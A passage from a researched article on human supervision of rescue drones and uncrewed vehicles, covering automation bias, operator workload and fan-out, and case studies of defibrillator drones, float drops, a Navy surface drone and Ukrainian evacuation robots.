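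The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be alarming in someone who has to confirm sightings of a swimmer, but the figure is probably too high. Only about half of the advice was right, so 45 per cent of all trials would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers seem to have counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, including people who were right from the start.

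Participants had a few seconds to decide what a half-hidden shape was, which resembles confirming a sighting from a drone. But they had no lives at stake, had not been on watch for hours and had nobody else to ask. For a search, the larger gap is that the experiment couldn't measure the second kind of mistake, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who reads "No person found" and moves on makes that mistake if the sailor is there. A better detector may not prevent it. The same paper cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people over-relied more on automation that was constantly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied.

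### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles killed three airmen from their own side, although people had the authority to hold fire. The manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

In late March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as a radar-homing missile. Its crew fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard the aircraft. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, attributes the loss to a combination of failings. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked the wider picture of friendly air traffic.

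The following week a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If three groups judged independently and each erred one time in ten, all three would be wrong together one time in a thousand. But these groups presumably relied on the same kind of radar and software, so an error that misled one was likely to mislead the others.

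In 2004, a team from the Army Research Laboratory reviewed the shootdowns. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* gives its two main findings. The first was "undisciplined automation", meaning that the designers automated functions without considering the effect on operators, who were left with whatever tasks remained. The second was that the crews misused the automation. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automatic settings. The crews also had some reason to trust Patriot, because it did well against real missiles. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory board called that part of its performance a "substantial success".

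Most rescue decisions are easier than the one in the Patriot case. An operator who confirms a sighting usually has more than a minute, and can call the boat back if the sighting was wrong. The decision to leave a search area is more like the Patriot case. If the operator and the commander both approve it after reading the same message from the same detector, the second approval adds very little. The commander should look at different evidence, such as a lookout's report or a second drone's pictures.

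### Losing track after a long watch

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed targets. He had people watch a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. The task is artificial, but its rare signals and long waits also make a search at sea hard to monitor.

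Operators also need time to take control. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car in non-emergency conditions, the drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. They were already in the driver's seat facing the road, whereas a drone operator may first have to work out which drone needs help, where it is and what it was trying to do. An order should therefore never depend on a quick takeover, and should specify what the drone does until the operator takes control.

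Takeover time also doesn't measure whether the operator understands the situation. An operator can take the controls within 2 seconds and still fly the drone towards the wrong object.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Extra vehicles make it harder to keep track of any one of them. A standard estimate of the limit is "fan-out", which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built from two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to put it right. Then

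fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose a search drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention. In those 120 seconds, the operator can give 30 seconds to each of four other drones, so the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can manage) is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

That assumes no drone ever has to wait. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain why drones do. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, may need time to get their bearings after switching, or may not have noticed that a vehicle needs help. The waiting time (WT) goes into the bottom of the fraction:

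fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds, the figure falls to 120 ÷ 50 + 1 = 3.4, or three drones in practice. Each of the last two rows of the table changes one more quantity.

| Situation | NT | IT | WT | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 120 s | 30 s | 0 s | 5.0 |
| Each drone waits for attention | 120 s | 30 s | 20 s | 3.4 |
| As above, and each drone also asks for a 15-second approval | 120 s | 45 s | 20 s | 2.8 |
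| As in the second row, but rough weather means drones need help sooner | 60 s | 30 s | 20 s | 2.2 |

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) also found a large effect from waiting in simulations. Including waiting cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators had lost awareness of the situation. Even when the software handled everything except the exceptions, lost awareness alone reduced the prediction by 36 per cent. Lost awareness is also a risk with vetoes, because an operator who is spared from answering every request still has to notice when one needs stopping.

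Fan-out is an upper limit and a poor staffing target. With five drones in the first row, the operator is busy for all of each 150-second cycle, with no time to study a picture. The averages also hide bunching, since a sighting tends to bring a question about it, a change to the search plan and a call from the boat all at once. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a slower robot can be left alone for longer, so a drone that searched at half speed might have a higher fan-out while covering less sea.

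Measured fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, varies widely with the task. An urban search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014), found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. *FleetScape* (2026) used the same theory to choose a fleet size for a study of inspection drones. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these tasks were take-offs after charging, which took the pilot about 5 seconds, while replanning a route took 51 seconds and manual control 38. These figures give roughly 9 to 12 drones per pilot, before accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the pilot's attention. The estimate is this high mostly because so many of the tasks were trivial.

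Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They took measurements from two trained commanders during a military exercise with real ground robots and drones in a mock town. Their algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 workload estimates, and the commanders completed their missions.

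The commanders managed this because they rarely dealt with single robots. They gave orders to groups, software chose which robots would go, and robots with low batteries could swap out automatically. The "hostiles" and "non-combatants" were printed tags that the robots could read reliably, so nobody had to decide whether a grey smudge was a head or a wave, the task that takes up an operator's time in a sea search. The study is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots, but not that one person can make the life-and-death judgements for all of them, and I would be surprised if anyone could.

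### Moral choices under time pressure

Some requests to an operator have no correct answer. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) simulated a hospital during a pandemic. Experienced ambulance nurses played the doctor and worked with a software agent to send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few places, and too little time to follow every guideline. The researchers tried three ways of sharing the work, from an agent that only advised to agents with more autonomy.

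The nurses felt in control of the team's moral choices when they saw the consequences soon afterwards, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. Of the experiments described here, this one is closest to choosing between two casualties, and its participants were professionals. But the study was exploratory and relied on interviews and on nurses thinking aloud, so it is better evidence of how they felt than of how well they chose.

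The effect of delay is a problem for anyone who relies on presets. A commander who decides in the morning that a drone may leave one casualty for another might not learn the result until evening. Rehearsing the mission in a sped-up simulation, as Devitt suggests, would at least let the commander see the possible consequences right after making the choice.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment that studies when people would hand triage decisions to software, and whether they would do so more readily if it shared their priorities. The DARPA-funded *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides triage scenarios for testing whether a language model can follow a chosen priority, such as fairness. It doesn't test whether medics would delegate to the models. Even if they would, that wouldn't prove much, because people may willingly hand decisions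 to software that shares their prejudices.

Machines can also influence what people consider right. *Robots in the moral loop* cites an experiment in which people who worked with an industrial robot became more likely to favour the greater good over a moral rule. Most research of this kind uses brief encounters and dilemmas with only two options, but rescuers can often find a third, such as launching another drone.

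The options shown on the screen also matter. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, the number of available actions affected how accurately and quickly people decided, and how much moral responsibility they assigned to the overseer. It did not affect how much they assigned to the developer. By changing the list of options, designers may therefore affect how much blame operators receive without receiving more themselves.

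### What helps, and where explanations did not

Training probably helps, though the West Point comparison can't separate its effect from the other traits that distinguish cadets. The most useful training may be about the particular detector an operator uses. The cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was, so an operator who knows that a drone misses half of all swimmers in rough water can act on that knowledge.

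Better evidence supports managing the operator's attention. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025), each participant supervised six simulated drones that searched a town for missing people. A program suggested up to three next actions, such as answering an alert or changing a detection threshold. With its help, participants found 20 per cent more targets and searched 26.2 per cent more of the area, and their reported workload hardly changed. Of the drone studies, this is the closest to a rescue, but most participants were computer science students or technology workers who played video games, and each search lasted only 20 minutes.

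The drones in that study also stopped and waited for the operator's answer only when the detector was very confident. When it was less confident, the drone took a closer look by itself, and the operator could join in or let the alert expire. A sea-search drone could do the same, except that it should keep following a likely swimmer while it waits.

Too many alerts can hide the important ones. In an early version, Barr and colleagues put the drones' alerts and the program's advice in separate tabs. Operators felt under pressure to answer the drones and often missed the advice, so the researchers merged the two lists and used different colours for alerts and advice. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on remote operators who helped automated vehicles past road works, found that stopped vehicles waited longer on average as requests increased. The wait was shortest when the operator could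 plan a path for the vehicle and longest when the operator had to guide its trajectory, which suggests that giving the vehicle a larger piece of work at a time shortens the wait.

The agent in the hospital simulation could explain itself by giving its confidence, the facts that had influenced it, or its reason for preferring one choice to another. The nurses made little use of these explanations during the task, although they later called them useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the nurses were short of time or trusted the agent too much. Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding to follow, especially among people who know little about AI, according to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues. The review favoured designs that make people check the advice for themselves.

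For a rescue drone, this suggests putting long explanations into rehearsals and debriefings and keeping the request short. "One chance in three that the sailor is still in this area" takes a second to read and is directly relevant to the decision. The screen could also show the picture first and have the operator say what it contains before showing the detector's result. That would take a few seconds, so it is better suited to decisions about leaving a search area than to decisions about tracking a possible swimmer.

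### How many approval points an order should contain

None of these experiments varied the number of approval points in a mission order, so they don't provide a figure, but they show that each approval takes attention that the others need. If three drones each require 30 seconds of attention in every 150-second cycle, the operator is busy 60 per cent of the time. If each drone also needs one 15-second approval per cycle, that rises to 90 per cent, and most new requests will have to wait.

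The rough inequality for deciding where to place approvals in the man-overboard mission included the chance that the operator would notice a wrong proposal. The evidence suggests that this chance varies. It probably falls when the operator is overloaded, has been on watch for hours or sees only the software's conclusion. An approval that would be worthwhile on its own may therefore be worthless if it is the tenth in a row.

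A rescue order for one drone and one sailor can therefore usually require only the two approvals that matter most in the man-overboard mission. The drone needs one before it leaves a sailor whom nobody has reported safe, and the other before it abandons one casualty for another.

An armed drone is different, because using force must still require approval, however busy the operator is. If the operator can't keep up, the commander should give them fewer drones.

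Commanders can also measure how well operator approval catches mistakes. During rehearsals, a trainer could insert plainly wrong proposals, such as leaving a search area when a swimmer is visible in the corner of the picture. If an operator rejects 14 out of 20, the best estimate is that they catch 70 per cent of such mistakes, although with so few trials the true figure could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. Some of these tests should come at the end of a long, uneventful watch, because a real request may arrive then.

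## What real rescues with uncrewed vehicles show

Schneider and Wildermuth (2016) found in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* that operators of rescue robots in practical use still either controlled everything or handed over a few functions, such as flying to a waypoint. Robots that could search an area alone and then alert someone existed only as experiments. Schneider and Wildermuth also considered a continuous link necessary at every degree of autonomy, whereas the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) group wants to do without one.

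Since then, some vehicles have begun to make whole journeys by themselves, but in the best-documented rescues, people still make nearly all the decisions at the start and end.

### Defibrillators by drone

A person in cardiac arrest loses roughly 7 to 10 per cent of their chance of survival with each minute without treatment. A bystander can shock the heart with a defibrillator before the ambulance comes, but a defibrillator is rarely nearby. Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2023), in *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival*, tested whether drones could bring one in time. From April 2021 to May 2022, five drones covered an area of western Sweden with about 200,000 inhabitants.

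Several people shared the work with the drone:

1. When the dispatch centre coded a call as a suspected cardiac arrest, software alerted a drone pilot.
2. The pilot obtained spoken approval from air traffic control.
3. The drone flew to the address by itself while the pilot watched.
4. The pilot picked a spot on the ground and winched the defibrillator down from 30 metres.
5. The dispatcher, who was still on the phone, decided whether to send the caller to fetch it.

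| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Suspected cardiac arrests | 211 |
| The drone took off | 72 |
| It delivered a defibrillator | 58 |
| It arrived before the ambulance | 37 of the 55 with both times known |
| The patient was in cardiac arrest and the ambulance crew treated them | 18 of the 37 |
| A bystander attached the drone's defibrillator | 6 |
| It gave a shock | 2 |
| The patient survived for 30 days | 1 |

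When the drone arrived first, its median lead was 3 minutes 14 seconds. Nobody was hurt, and no defibrillator failed. The survivor made a full neurological recovery, but Schierbeck (2022), who reported the case, was uncertain how much the drone's earlier arrival had mattered.

Most of the losses came before take-off. A later review, *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care*, attributes them largely to rules set in advance, which the counts support. Of the 139 alerts without a flight, 70 per cent were blocked by limits on weather, darkness, delivery zones or air traffic control's opening hours. Technical problems stopped only 11 per cent, and the dispatch centre cancelled the rest.

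A Danish trial in Aalborg did worse. The drone flew to 16 of the 49 suspected cardiac arrests during its working hours and beat the ambulance three times, by 6 seconds, 39 seconds and 2 minutes 25 seconds, according to *Semi-autonomous drones can rapidly deliver a defibrillator to cardiac arrest locations* (Sjøgren, 2025). Nobody used the defibrillator it brought. The area included a main road to the university hospital, so ambulances were often close already, and the choice of area therefore determined much of the result.

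### The caller who never hears about the defibrillator

In 12 of the 18 Swedish cardiac arrests where the drone arrived first, nobody attached its defibrillator. Recordings of the calls showed that dispatchers seldom mentioned it. A dispatcher's instruction to use the device worked rather like an approval point, because without one it usually stayed on the ground with its siren sounding.

*Dispatcher nurses' experiences of handling drones equipped with automated external defibrillators* (Dalby-Pedersen, Bergström and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten of the nurses who took these calls. The nurses had a written protocol but rarely used it. Some described tunnel vision while coaching frightened callers through chest compressions. The drone appeared on their screens as one more tab among those for ambulances, fire engines and police cars. One nurse thought a break of two or three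 minutes in compressions was reasonable, while another thought there should be none. A third nurse had cancelled drones a few times because an ambulance was about to arrive, although the trial's rule was to send a drone however close the ambulance was.

In June 2022 the dispatch centre introduced a 20-minute online course, instructions at each desk, a practice defibrillator, a colleague to prompt the dispatcher, and a tablet showing that colleague a photograph of where the device lay. In *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators*, Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2026) listened to calls from before and after these changes. They counted only cases in which the drone arrived first and a bystander had started resuscitation. Dispatchers told the caller to fetch the defibrillator in 7 of 22 cases before and 23 of 40 after. Bystanders attached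 it in 6 cases before and 20 after.

The rise is encouraging, but with so few cases it could be partly luck, and press coverage had made the project better known in the meantime. Two patients received a shock in each period. A defibrillator can help only some heart rhythms, so attaching defibrillators to more patients doesn't necessarily save more people.

The instructions in the same study required dispatchers to mention the defibrillator whenever there were several bystanders, and to use their judgement when there was only one. Judging by the percentages in the paper, they mentioned it in 23 of 36 calls with several bystanders and 7 of 26 with one, so they followed the mandatory rule less than two-thirds of the time. Some callers were too distraught, refused to help or lost the connection, which no rule could have prevented. Software that executes a mission order wouldn't forget a step,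 but it also wouldn't notice that an elderly caller could barely manage the compressions.

Even a caller who gets the instruction needs time. *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response* reports a British simulation with real flights and lone bystanders. The drone took off a median of 2 minutes 18 seconds after the call. The first shock came 4 minutes 35 seconds after the drone arrived, though fetching the defibrillator took only 16 seconds.

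### Floats for swimmers

Drones that drop floats have a much simpler chain of command. At Lennox Head in Australia in 2018, beachgoers raised the alarm about two teenagers in a three-metre swell. A lifeguard supervisor launched a drone, flew it out and dropped a float within one to two minutes, according to TRT World's *Australian lifesaving drone makes first rescue*. The supervisor thought lifeguards would have needed a few minutes more to reach the teenagers.

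In June 2026, a New York firefighter patrolling Rockaway Beach by drone saw two swimmers in trouble 20 minutes after the lifeguards had gone off duty. He dropped a float that inflated in the water and kept both swimmers up until rescuers, including an off-duty lifeguard, brought them in, according to the fire department's account in FOX 5 NY's *FDNY drone helps rescue swimmers in distress off Rockaway Beach*. Putman (2026) reports in *N.J. sheriff's office uses drone to aid in ocean rescue* that a New Jersey detective sent out a float by drone the following month while crews were on their way.

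The drone's pilot also decided to drop the float, so nobody had to wait for approval. This arrangement is sensible because a float dropped by mistake does little harm, while one dropped late may be useless. It depends on having a pilot at the beach with live video.

A drone can help rescuers find and reach someone without dropping any equipment. In February 2026 a surfer off Santa Barbara, California, lost his board after dark and clung to a lobster-trap buoy about 400 metres out. The fire department found him with an infrared camera, and the drone then hovered above him with a floodlight while its operator directed rescue swimmers to him. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Clinging to a Lobster Buoy, Santa Barbara Surfer Rescued Offshore at Haskell’s* (2026) reports that they reached him within 30 minutes. The drone did almost exactly the same job as the one in the NPS sailor-overboard mission,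 except that its operator stayed in control throughout and no battery limit or time-out sent it home early.

### A surveillance boat picks up two aviators

On 8 June 2026, a US Army Apache helicopter came down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. A Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed US Navy boat, picked up both crew members and carried them to another location, where a helicopter lifted them out. An operator piloted the boat remotely, and the operation took two hours, according to AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. The Citizen's *What is the sea drone that rescued US helicopter crew?* describes the rescue as the first known American use of an uncrewed military vessel to recover people at sea.

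The rescue seems to have been improvised. The Navy had been using these boats in the region only since March, and Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told AFP that they were there for surveillance and not necessarily equipped for search and rescue. The boat can follow a planned route by itself, but SlashGear's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas* reports that people dispatched it and guided it to the aviators.

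Brutzman and colleagues propose that a vehicle qualify for rescue beside the ship before anyone trusts it with rescue at a distance. There is no public evidence that the Corsair had passed such a test. It still helped save two people, which is a fair argument against making qualification an absolute requirement when the alternative is to send nothing. The argument is weaker for a boat without a live operator, because nobody could make up for what its designers had left out. AFP's account doesn't cover who diverted the boat, how it located the aviators or how they got aboard, details that the next crew would need.

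### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has by far the most experience with rescues by uncrewed vehicles. Russian drones attack medics as well as the wounded, so a soldier may wait days for evacuation, and units increasingly send ground robots instead of medics. Antena 3's *„Un eveniment istoric”. Ucraina a reușit o premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the Third Army Corps' robots alone evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers in their first year.

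In one evacuation in the Kharkiv region, an operator and a navigator, commanded by a squad leader, were using a robot to carry a wounded soldier when it got stuck in mud in an open field. They sent a smaller robot, which pulled it free, and the journey took more than six hours (UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*). Many NPS orders would have the robot "halt and await further orders" in an exception like this. With a working link, that would have led to the same rescue, but without one the soldier would have lain in the open until someone came to look.

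Other missions went worse. Near Kostyantynivka, a robot brought supplies to a wounded soldier who was hiding with two prisoners. Russian forces detected the movement and attacked, killing one prisoner and damaging the robot's wheels. A second robot and an evacuation team later got the soldier and the surviving prisoner out, according to Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots*. As the title suggests, soldiers also risk their lives to recover broken robots, which exposes them to the kind of danger that uncrewed vehicles are meant to spare them.

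People who need rescuing may be afraid of the vehicle sent to help them. A wounded soldier of the Khartiia brigade hid under his poncho whenever he heard a drone. When one stopped above him and shone a light on him, he expected to die, until a recorded voice called him by his call sign in Ukrainian and told him to crawl towards the light. *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex* retells his story from The New York Times. In another rescue, in April 2026, a 77-year-old woman walking out of the fighting near Lyman met a robot with a blanket on which its operator had painted "Grandma, get on!", according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). She got on, and a reconnaissance drone kept watch.

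Ground robots are beginning to drive themselves. A National Guard regiment scanned a route with a laser, built a three-dimensional model of it and sent a robot nearly 20 kilometres along it without an operator intervening. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports the regiment's view that operators can watch for mines and ambushes instead of steering, and that the robot can keep going if the satellite link fails. This is the closest the war has come to a mission order, although the report doesn't describe anyone being rescued on that trip. In October 2026, soldiers evacuated a wounded infantryman by air in an adapted bomber drone that they had tested beforehand, but a pilot controlled it all the way.

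### What responders keep for themselves

*Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020) reports that emergency responders around 2020 mostly flew drones by hand or along preset waypoints. The paper introduces DroneResponse, the University of Notre Dame's system for supervising several search drones at once. Agrawal and colleagues planned the system's river rescues with emergency responders. In these rescues, drones search and track while people confirm sightings and send the boat. Researchers are interested in voice and touch-feedback controls, but emergency services seldom use them.

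*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) recounts earlier research in which firefighters wanted precise information and reliable communication, and doubted that a drone could deal with an emergency or make decisions. The Swedish nurses asked for the drone's real-time location, a clearer place on the screen, more training, and a colleague who would listen in and speak up. They didn't ask to control the flight. A Ukrainian deputy commander quoted by Defense News likewise wants autonomy to save people's time "so that they can make decisions on how to apply the tool".

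Responders therefore seem content to let vehicles travel and keep watch on their own, but want to keep any decision that commits a rescuer or interrupts care. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and design work. It would be more convincing if crews had used both kinds of system for a season and researchers had recorded which one they switched off.

### What people settled in advance, and what waiting cost

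| Rescue | Settled beforehand | Decided at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish defibrillator drones | Which calls trigger an alert; where, when and in what weather a drone may fly | Permission to take off; the drop point; whether the caller should fetch the device |
| Floats for swimmers | Little beyond the float and, at Rockaway, the patrol | Where to fly and when to drop |
| Corsair boat | Its surveillance role | Apparently the whole rescue |
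| Ukrainian ground robots | The route, and sometimes a meeting point with an armoured vehicle | How to get round mud, mines and attacks; whether to send a second robot |

Only the Swedish drones flew under anything like a mission order, and even their written instructions covered the conditions for flying in more detail than the purpose of the flight. The other crews could improvise because they had a link to their vehicles. None of these rescues is known to have continued after a vehicle lost contact and fell back on presets, so they don't really test the situation the NPS method is meant for.

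Sweden is also the only case with timings good enough to show how much waiting for approval delayed the drones. The median time from dispatch to take-off was 80 seconds, including the call to air traffic control, and half of all flights took off between 77 and 86 seconds after dispatch, so pilots can't often have waited long for an answer. Still, in the quarter of cases where the drone beat the ambulance by the smallest margins, its median lead was only 66 seconds. Saving 30 seconds before take-off would have increased that lead by nearly half.

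The more serious delays happened when there was nobody to ask for permission. Closed air traffic control accounts for about 31 of the alerts without a flight, more than the drones' technical faults and dark evenings combined. A change from Swedish to European flight rules then grounded the drones for two months. Permission granted in advance for a fixed area, height and set of conditions, as in a mission order, would help more than a faster phone call. Someone would still need to be able to withdraw that permission, because other aircraft also save lives. In Denmark, the drone had to land or stay on the ground whenever a medical or rescue helicopter needed the airspace.

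### Successes without a denominator

Besides one man's case, the Swedish researchers reported the 139 alerts without a flight and the 12 defibrillators that nobody attached. Those counts make their trial more useful than the press reports of beach rescues. There is no such count for the floats. *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine*, a review, concludes that drones get flotation to people much faster than standard rescue does, but speed doesn't show how often a float lands out of reach or a drone searches the wrong stretch of water.

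The Ukrainian figures are larger but no easier to use. The special forces unit Artan reported that its robots rescued 45 soldiers in the summer of 2026 but, as London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* points out, not how many journeys or vehicles that took, so nobody can calculate a success rate. UA.News reports that ground robots carried out 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October, but that they account for at most 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations. If the Third Army Corps' 600 evacuations were the only ones by robot in a year, that share would imply at least 200,000 medical evacuations, so the sources may be counting different things. Ukraine also has good reasons not to publish which robots fail and where.

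Fire departments and lifeguards have no such reason. They could log every launch, including those that found nobody, and record who made each decision and when.
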